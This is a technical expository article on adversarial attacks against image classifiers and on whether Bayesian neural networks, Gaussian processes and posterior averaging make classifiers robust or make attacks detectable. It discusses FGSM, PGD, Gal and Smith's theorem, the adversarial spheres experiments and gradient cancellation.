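# Bayesian perspectives on adversarial attacks: robustness bounds and the role of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers

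## Adversarial examples, Bayesian classifiers and the two kinds of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In the usual illustration, an attacker shifts the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labeled the picture correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence.

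One family of proposed defences comes from Bayesian statistics. An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian classifier uses many sets of weights that all fit the training data, averages their predictions, and can measure how much those predictions differ. The hope is that an attack pushes an input into a region where the training data do little to constrain the predictions. The predictions would then differ, which would either weaken the attack or reveal it.

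Adversarial attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to construct adversarial examples efficiently, by following the gradient of a function that measures the attacker's success. Many defences have since passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks, so it matters a good deal exactly what an attacker is allowed to do.

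### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make, as measured by a chosen norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. In a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels is a change of 0.1 in $L_\infty$, 2.8 in $L_2$ and 784 in $L_0$. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can therefore make the first change but not the second, while one with an $L_0$ budget of one pixel can make only the second. A claim of robustness is definite only if it specifies both the norm and the budget.

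Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights, and $L$ the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. For a neural network this maximum has no formula, so attackers approximate it. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

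$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction, which is the best possible move if the loss is linear in the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works by starting from a linear model, whose score is $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts this score by $w^\top\delta$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the input has $n$ pixels, the FGSM perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score moves by 3.92. Random changes of plus or minus 0.1 would typically move it by about 0.14, because they mostly cancel.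 Common neural network designs are nonlinear but stay close to linear over short distances, because that makes them easier to train.

In early experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made a simple linear classifier wrong on 99.9% of the test images. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Much of the interest in Bayesian methods comes from this high confidence, because it shows that the single network's confidence did not indicate that anything was wrong.

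Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\epsilon$, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For $L_\infty$ that just means clipping each pixel. Attackers commonly run 10, 20 or 40 steps, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, which led them to conjecture that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

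Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. It depends on both the attack and the classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues included FGSM examples in the training data (adversarial training), the error of their stronger network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a robust accuracy of about 82%. A better attack could lower that figure, and running an attack cannot prove that it finds the worst perturbation. Such a guarantee requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction in a stated way.

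Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model. If the model is a Bayesian classifier, the attacker can also draw any number of networks from its distribution over networks. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that works only against attackers who know less is hard to rely on.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights $w$ in place of one fixed set. Before training, that distribution is the prior $p(w)$, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

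$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

Weights that explain the data well and are plausible under the prior receive a high posterior probability. To classify a new input $x$, the BNN averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y\mid x,w_i).$$

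The sum on the right is what a computer evaluates, with $M$ networks $w_1,\dots,w_M$ drawn from the posterior.

Gal and Smith (2018) illustrate the intuition with a toy example in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The networks they sample from a BNN all pass through the training points but differ rather arbitrarily elsewhere. Averaging over them pulls the prediction towards 50:50 where data are missing.

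Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic network, since it runs over every possible setting of the weights. The BNNs used in experiments are therefore all approximations, of varying quality.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual reference. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lower where the posterior probability is higher. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. If run for long enough, HMC yields samples from the true posterior, but this takes a lot of computation because each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 of Google's specialised processors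 for a 20-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters.

Even HMC is an imperfect reference. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate HMC runs and found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence test, but some individual weights failed it badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later analysed the same samples and found that the runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. One of the three runs was worse than the other two on every corruption tested.

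Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. In the common "mean-field" version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian with a mean and a variance. This doubles the number of parameters, which is still practical for large networks. However, $q$ typically settles around one solution, while the true posterior spreads over many. Gillis and Trappenberg, in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), argue that this systematically understates the uncertainty.

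Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Leaving it on after training and running the same input through the network many times gives a spread of predictions, and one can interpret this procedure as variational inference with a very restricted $q$. A network that already uses dropout needs no extra training, and prediction takes one pass per sample. However, the random sub-networks closely resemble one another, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

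Izmailov and colleagues counted how often each method chose the same label as HMC on the CIFAR-10 test images. Mean-field variational inference agreed with HMC on 88.8% of images. An ensemble of 50 ordinary networks, trained separately from different random starts, agreed on 91.5%, although many people do not count ensembles as Bayesian. One HMC run agreed with the other runs on 94.0%. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the agreement of mean-field inference fell to 75.5%. Attacked inputs are also altered, though in a different way, so a result about a dropout or mean-field network may not carry over to the exact posterior, or vice versa.

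A better approximation of the posterior also doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. On the corrupted images, HMC averaged 70.9% accuracy, against 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for a single ordinary network. The result surprised the researchers who found it, though the corruption was random, not adversarial.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes (GPs) avoid much of the difficulty of approximation. A GP is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel $k(x,x')$ that specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A popular choice is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, which makes the function's values similar at nearby inputs, with the correlation fading over a distance $\ell$.

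Suppose the training inputs are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with observed values $\mathbf{y}$ that carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $x_*$. If the prior mean is zero, the standard formulas for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others give the posterior mean and variance of the function at $x_*$:

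$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad
v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the training inputs are. With a single noise-free observation, the variance is 0.63 of the prior variance at distance $\ell$ and 0.9999 of it at distance $3\ell$, where the observation provides almost no information. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the data lie, not on the labels $\mathbf{y}$.

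These formulas apply when the observations are numbers with Gaussian noise. For class labels, a curve converts the function's value to a probability between 0 and 1, so we must again approximate the posterior, though the approximation is much milder than for a neural network.

A BNN with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors on its weights becomes a GP as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Its output is a sum of contributions from independent random units, and with suitable scaling the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian. The network's architecture determines the GP's kernel. Later work extended the limit to deep networks. Theorems about GPs can therefore bear on neural networks, though real networks have finite width.

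### Splitting the uncertainty

A classifier can predict 50:50 because an image is ambiguous, as when a scrawl could be a 1 or a 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and even knowing the right model would not remove it. A 50:50 prediction can also come from epistemic uncertainty, where the image is unlike anything in the training data, so different models that fit the data give different answers.

Entropy puts numbers on both. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, summed over the classes $c$. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even one, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a Bayesian classifier, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly:

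$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{w}\,p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The expectations are over the posterior. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights if told the label of $x$. It is never negative and never exceeds the total.

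Suppose a posterior contains two equally probable networks, and there are two classes. For one input, the networks give class A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. Each network is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056, so the mutual information is $0.693 - 0.056 = 0.637$. For another input, both networks output 0.5. The average and total entropy are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. The two cases differ only in how the total entropy divides between the networks' own entropy and the mutual information. The first case occurs in practice. For some CIFAR-10 images, some of the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues give the true label a probability near 1, while others give it a probability near 0.

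A more important case for attacks is when both networks give 0.99 to the wrong class. The total entropy is then 0.056, and the mutual information is 0 because it measures disagreement between models and both make the same prediction. There was early reason to worry about this, since researchers had noticed by 2014 that one adversarial example often fools several networks with different architectures or training data.

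Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, point out that the measure is meaningful only if the prior and the likelihood suit the problem. The meaning of "epistemic" is also disputed. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the mutual information. If all the training data come from one region, the mutual information about another region can stay at $\log 2$ however much data is collected from the first, yet a single label from the second removes it. For detecting attacks, the measure matters more than the definition, because a detector can only use a number that it can compute.

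### Three claims about attacks

"Bayesian classifiers are robust" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

Robustness in a Bayesian classifier can mean that the averaged prediction, the class with the highest posterior predictive probability, stays correct for every perturbation within the attack budget. Robust accuracy tests this only if the attacker targets the average rather than one sampled network. Goodfellow and colleagues reported early on that neither model averaging nor dropout made networks much less vulnerable.

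Epistemic uncertainty can serve as a defence by revealing the attack. Even if the label is wrong every time, the defence works if this uncertainty rises enough on attacked inputs for the system to set them aside (selective prediction). But an attacker can target the uncertainty too. A perturbation that changes the label while keeping the networks in agreement defeats the detector, so testing only with attacks on the label can overstate how well the detector works. Feng and colleagues evaluate the labels and the detection separately.

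Robustness can also mean a proven bound, for instance on the probability that an attack succeeds or on how far any perturbation within the budget can move the prediction. A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only under its own assumptions. Feng and colleagues remark that certified guarantees so far apply to much smaller perturbations than the ones researchers normally test with. A correct bound can still be of little use if the budget it covers is tiny, or if it describes the exact posterior of a network that people can only run with an approximate one.

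## Why an ideal Bayesian classifier would have no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith formalized the hope that disagreement between networks will expose an attack. They proved that a Bayesian classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The proof is short, and the conditions are the more substantial part of the result.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns two classes, 0 and 1, and a classifier whose averaged probability of class 1, $p(x)$, varies continuously with the input. A prediction counts as confident if $p$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, for a threshold such as $\tau = 0.1$. (Gal and Smith write the threshold as $\epsilon$, the usual letter for the perturbation budget.)

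Two kinds of input count as adversarial in this argument. One is an input far from all training data that the classifier still labels confidently, such as a picture of noise that it classifies as a digit with probability 0.95. The other is a confidently labeled input with a small perturbation added, which the classifier then confidently assigns to another class.

This definition differs from the usual one in that it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and it doesn't count an input as adversarial if the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.6. So the theorem is about whether uncertainty reveals an attack. A classifier that must always output a label could have no adversarial examples under this definition and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

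The invariance condition requires the network to have built-in invariance to every transformation that does not change the label, such as shifting a photograph by a few pixels. These are all $T$ with $p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid T(x))$ for the training inputs. A network that fits a training image then also fits every transformed copy of it. The originals and copies together form the augmented training set, which may be infinite. Every network in the posterior assigns probability 1 to the correct class at every point of this set, and no point has both labels.

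The uncertainty condition concerns everything else. Since $p$ is continuous and equals exactly 0 or 1 at each augmented training point $x$, there is a ball of some radius $\delta_x > 0$ around $x$ in which the prediction stays confident. Outside all these balls, the mutual information between the label and the weights must exceed

$$H(\tau) = -\tau\log\tau - (1-\tau)\log(1-\tau),$$

which is the entropy of a prediction exactly at the threshold. For $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.325 nats.

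Now take any input. If it lies outside the balls, then

$$H(p(x)) \;\ge\; I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \;>\; 0.325,$$

because mutual information never exceeds the total entropy. A two-class prediction has an entropy that high only if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the classifier isn't confident and the input isn't adversarial. (With a mutual information of 0.4 nats, $p$ would have to lie between about 0.14 and 0.86.) If the input lies inside a ball, the classifier confidently gives it the label of the training point at the centre, which is taken to be correct. That covers every input.

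If every network gives its answer a probability of 1, the mutual information reaches 0.325 nats when one network in ten answers differently from the rest. If half the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.8 and half give it 0.2, the mutual information is only 0.193 nats, which fails the condition even though the average prediction is 0.5. The condition is therefore stricter than the proof requires, since high total entropy would be enough. Mutual information becomes necessary once the training data contain ambiguous inputs, because their entropy is high even when the networks agree.

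The argument also applies to classifiers that aren't Bayesian. Gal and Smith point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier meets its conditions if it has the right invariances and answers "don't know" beyond some distance. A posterior is attractive because it might supply the "don't know" by itself, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn it from examples, and nobody can collect examples of every input that is unlike the data.

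### What the proof leaves open

Gal and Smith say they have not shown that such a network exists. Taken literally, their definition rules one out. The balls can't fill the whole space, because $p$ has to pass through 0.5 somewhere between the classes, so some class-1 ball has a point on its edge that lies outside every other ball. Just inside the edge $p$ is above 0.9, so by continuity it is at least 0.9 at that point, and the total entropy there is at most 0.325. But the edge is not part of the ball, so the definition requires the mutual information at that point to exceed 0.325. This is impossible because mutual information can't exceed total entropy.

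This is easy to repair by taking the ball around a class-1 point to be a region where $p > 0.1$, and the ball around a class-0 point to be one where $p < 0.9$. The classifier is then never confident of the opposite class inside a ball, $p$ can vary between the ball's center and its edge, and the proof works almost unchanged.

The missing radius is a more serious problem. Continuity guarantees only that each $\delta_x$ is above zero, and over infinitely many augmented points the radii may shrink towards zero. On MNIST, a ball must have radius 2.8 to contain every change within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Limiting how fast $p$ changes would guarantee a radius: if $p$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it stays confident up to a distance of at least $0.1/L$. But a radius of 2.8 then requires $L = 0.036$, and at that rate $p$ needs a distance of 28 to go from 1 to 0, which is the distance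 between an all-black image and an all-white one. A single limit on the slope is therefore too strict, because the prediction has to be nearly flat around the data and much steeper between the classes.

The proof also compares each input only with the centre of its own ball, which relies on an unstated assumption. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with a class-0 training point at 0 and a class-1 training point at 1. Let $p$ be below 0.1 for inputs up to 0.45 and above 0.9 for inputs from 0.55 onwards, with plenty of disagreement in between. The classifier confidently puts 0.44 in class 0 and 0.56 in class 1. If 0.12 counts as a small perturbation, this pair is an adversarial example under the theorem's own definition, and the two conditions do not exclude it. The input 0.56 may really belong to class 1, but saying so assumes that the true boundary runs where the balls put it. Without that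 assumption, the theorem needs the confident regions of the two classes to be further apart than the attacker's budget.

In standard datasets, training images of different classes are far enough apart to allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between such images. It was 0.737 on MNIST, where a common perturbation limit is 0.1, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where it is 0.031. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the distance was 0.094 against a limit of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. They also proved that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate under every perturbation up to $r$. Gal and Smith lack an existence proof of this kind. However,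 the classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and the proof doesn't apply where classes overlap.

As formally defined, the invariance condition is nearly circular. It allows any mapping that sends a training image to another image of the same class, however different the two look. The augmented training set then contains every valid image, so the condition amounts to assuming that the network already labels them all correctly. Gal and Smith clearly have a narrower set of transformations in mind, such as shifts and local deformations. In that case the theorem still holds, but the classifier may reject valid images that no such transformation can produce from a training image. In the extreme case, a classifier that recognises exact copies of its training images and rejects everything else has no adversarial examples, but it is useless in practice. Gal and Smith take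 high test accuracy, above 99% on MNIST for a dropout network, as evidence that real networks capture enough of the invariances.

Ordinary networks badly violate the uncertainty condition. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images varied substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of one class vary in about 10. The ideal classifier would be confident only near the data, so to match it, averaging over a posterior would have to remove nearly all of this high-confidence region.

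Exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee that uncertainty rises away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple example. If only two hypotheses are possible and the data rule one out, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. They then studied infinitely wide networks, where inference is exact. With the distance-based kernel described earlier, uncertainty rises away from the data, as the theorem requires. With the kernel that corresponds to ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, it did not follow this pattern. In one test on pairs of MNIST digits, the least uncertain picture of clothing had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain genuine digit. HMC on finite networks gave similar results on small problems.

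D'Angelo and Henning also found that the two conditions can conflict. If a kernel has a built-in periodic pattern, a few cycles of data determine the function everywhere, and the uncertainty far from the data disappears. This is harmless if the pattern continues there, but a modeller usually knows only that it holds where there are data.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold, the set of inputs on which real data lie. The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then found errors using a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length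 after every step, so that it never leaves its sphere. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how errors can be very rare yet close to the data. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients lay outside this range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A typical point's length is spread across all directions, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker moves the point towards directions where the coefficients are wrong in the same way.

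Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any classifier with a nonzero error rate. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n = 500$, the bound is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million.

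In reply, Gal and Smith build rotation invariance into the network. Its output can then depend only on the length of the input, so one training point from each sphere fixes the prediction on both, and the 500-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional, with data at lengths 1 and 1.3. This leaves no errors on the spheres, as it would in an ordinary rotation-invariant network. The posterior adds uncertainty at other lengths, where a single network could be confident without justification.

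Without the invariance, the ideal BNN has no adversarial examples on the spheres, but it refuses nearly every valid point because random points in 500 dimensions are so far apart that small balls around the training data cover almost none of the spheres. The bound applies to any set of points on the sphere, including those a classifier refuses. If it refuses just 1% of points, the average valid point is within about 0.10 of a refused one, so an attacker can easily cause a refusal even when they can't cause a wrong answer.

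The reply works because the designer knows the exact symmetry of the data, which nobody does for photographs. The spheres may also be an unusually hard case. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) cites later theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable for some widely spread distributions, but not when each class is concentrated enough.

Building in a correct invariance can even make a classifier less robust. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, took two grey images with $d$ pixels, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. A linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2. If it must give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the sum of the pixels, and the margin falls to $2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.07 for an image of MNIST's size. The shifted images themselves remain at least 1.41 apart, so the data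 do not force the margin to be this small. Fully connected networks were also more robust than shift-invariant ones on MNIST. In terms of the theorem, an invariance extends the set of points with balls around them but can make the balls tiny.

In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) tested a Bayesian classifier on the 500-dimensional spheres. They used logistic regression on the squared coordinates, a model simple enough that they could sample its posterior accurately, and trained it on only 1,000 points. Their attacker could move an input any distance along the sphere.

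| Method | Average probability of the true class on new points | Highest probability of the wrong class found by the attacker | Same inputs, newly drawn models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak) | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
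| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetry-aware prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

Posterior sampling behaves much as the theory predicts. The attacker can still raise the probability of the wrong class to just above one half, but cannot cause a confident error, and a new sample of models classifies most of the same inputs correctly. The attacker can cause confident errors in the ensemble, and the attack also works on a second ensemble trained in the same way. The Laplace approximation avoids confident errors, but only because it gives uncertain predictions for every input, which makes it useless as a classifier. For the last row, Bekasov and Murray used a prior that centres all the weights on a common unknown value, which favours a spherical boundary without forcing one. This gave the best result by far, so even a soft preference for the symmetry helped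 here, although the model has only one weight per coordinate.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), however, describes a non-Bayesian method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for this dataset from a modest number of points. Plain nearest neighbours fails because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a random point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere.

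### Manifold MNIST

To test the theory on images, Gal and Smith built Manifold MNIST, a dataset for which they could calculate how probable each image was. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each MNIST digit into a code of two numbers and reconstructs an image from the code. They kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, and added up the bumps to get a density for each class. They then drew 5,000 codes from these densities and decoded them to get the training images. To find the density of any other image, they averaged the probability of producing it over many random codes.

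When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell during the attack while the digits still looked like the originals. For a BNN sampled with HMC, the mutual information was high where the density was low. They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but accumulates gradients over its steps. Against the BNN, each step used the gradient of one newly sampled network.

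| Budget | Network | Attack changes the label | Random noise changes the label | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Deterministic | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Deterministic | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At a budget of 0.2, the attack outperformed noise by 9 percentage points on the BNN and by 94 on the deterministic network. Under attack, the deterministic network was almost always wrong, with confidence close to 100%. But noise alone changed 23% of the BNN's labels and only 3% of the deterministic network's, so part of the BNN's advantage against the attack comes with a general instability.

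This result was encouraging in 2018, but it is weak evidence by later standards. The images come from a two-dimensional set with three classes, and some of them are ambiguous, which the theorem excludes. The main worry is that the attack may have failed because it lacked a good direction, since the gradient from one random network is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the average of many. Gal and Smith chose a method known to work with noisy gradients, but they did not try averaging the gradient over many networks at each step.

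### Where dropout is wrongly certain

Gal and Smith then compared HMC with dropout on ordinary MNIST. They decoded a grid of two-number codes into images and measured the mutual information at each point. They found gaps far from the data, where the dropout networks agreed with one another but the HMC samples did not. Some images in these gaps don't look like anything in particular, yet the dropout network labels them with high probability.

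An attacker can find the gaps without gradients by querying the network across the grid, keeping the codes where its uncertainty is low, and decoding those furthest from the training data. In a small test with 15 images, this produced a meaningless image with a confident label in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack.

Gal and Smith suggest averaging several dropout networks trained from different random starts, reasoning that their gaps fall in different places. This filled some of the gaps. With four networks, the success rate of the momentum attack on MNIST fell from 0.37 to 0.26 at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.175 it was still 0.79, down from 0.91. On photographs of cats and dogs, they used the mutual information to detect attacked images. The chance that an attacked image scored higher than a clean one rose from 0.63 with a single dropout network to 0.77 with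 five; guessing would give 0.5.

Later theory explains some failures of this kind. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked at ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance of the output is then

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b],$$

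where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ a constant offset. Each $a_i$ is linear in $x$ apart from a constant, so every term is convex, and so is the sum. A convex function on the line between two points never rises above the larger of its values at the ends. If dropout is certain at two clusters of data, it must therefore be certain everywhere between them, whatever the prior or the training method. HMC and the limiting Gaussian process both became more uncertain there, so the fault lies with the approximation. Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent the right variance, but Foong and colleagues found that training often doesn't find it. Their theorem is about the space between clusters, so it doesn't directly account for gaps out beyond the data.

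Ensembles can also underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network size and the amount of training data, using both dropout and ensembles of ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information collapsed for large networks trained on few images, where one would expect the posterior to be widest. In that setting, and for small networks trained on many images, it was lower on images of house numbers than on CIFAR-10's test images. A detector based on it would have done worse than chance even on these unattacked inputs.

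## How averaging over networks can cancel the attack gradient

Averaging might also protect a classifier directly, without anyone checking its uncertainty. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss. If every network in a posterior is vulnerable, but each in a different direction, then a step that raises one network's loss lowers another's, and the gradients may cancel when the attacker averages them. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that the gradients cancel exactly for very wide networks and unlimited data. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the same six researchers (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for data in a flat subspace.

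### Gradients that point off the data

Both papers assume that the data manifold has fewer dimensions than the space of all inputs. In MNIST, for instance, the corner pixels are always black, so brightening one moves an image off the manifold.

Suppose a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. Moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so any nonzero loss gradient must be perpendicular to it. If the data filled a region of the full input space, the gradient inside that region would be zero, and a gradient attack would have no direction to follow. Carbone and colleagues conclude that in their limit a network can be vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the data have fewer dimensions than the input space. Lower-dimensional data don't guarantee vulnerability, since the loss can be flat in the off-manifold directions too.

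Zero loss actually implies more than this. A squared error is never negative, so a point with zero loss is a minimum in every direction, and the loss gradient there is zero off the manifold as well. The chain rule gives the same answer:

$$\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

which vanishes when $f(x)=y$, however steep $f$ is. Taken literally, then, the 2020 theorem about the expected loss gradient holds for each network separately, and averaging adds nothing. The quantity that matters is $\nabla_x f$, the gradient of the network's output. (For a classifier, the output here is the score before its conversion to a probability.) If the output is steep, the loss climbs quickly once the input leaves the data point, and an attacker can also follow the score itself. The later theorems of Bortolussi and colleagues are about this output gradient.

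### Mirror-image networks

Let the data lie on the line $x_2=0$, and let the true function there be $x_1$. For any $c$, the function $x_1 + c\,x_2$ fits the data perfectly, and its gradient in the $x_2$ direction is $c$. The function $x_1 - c\,x_2$ fits equally well and has the opposite gradient in that direction.

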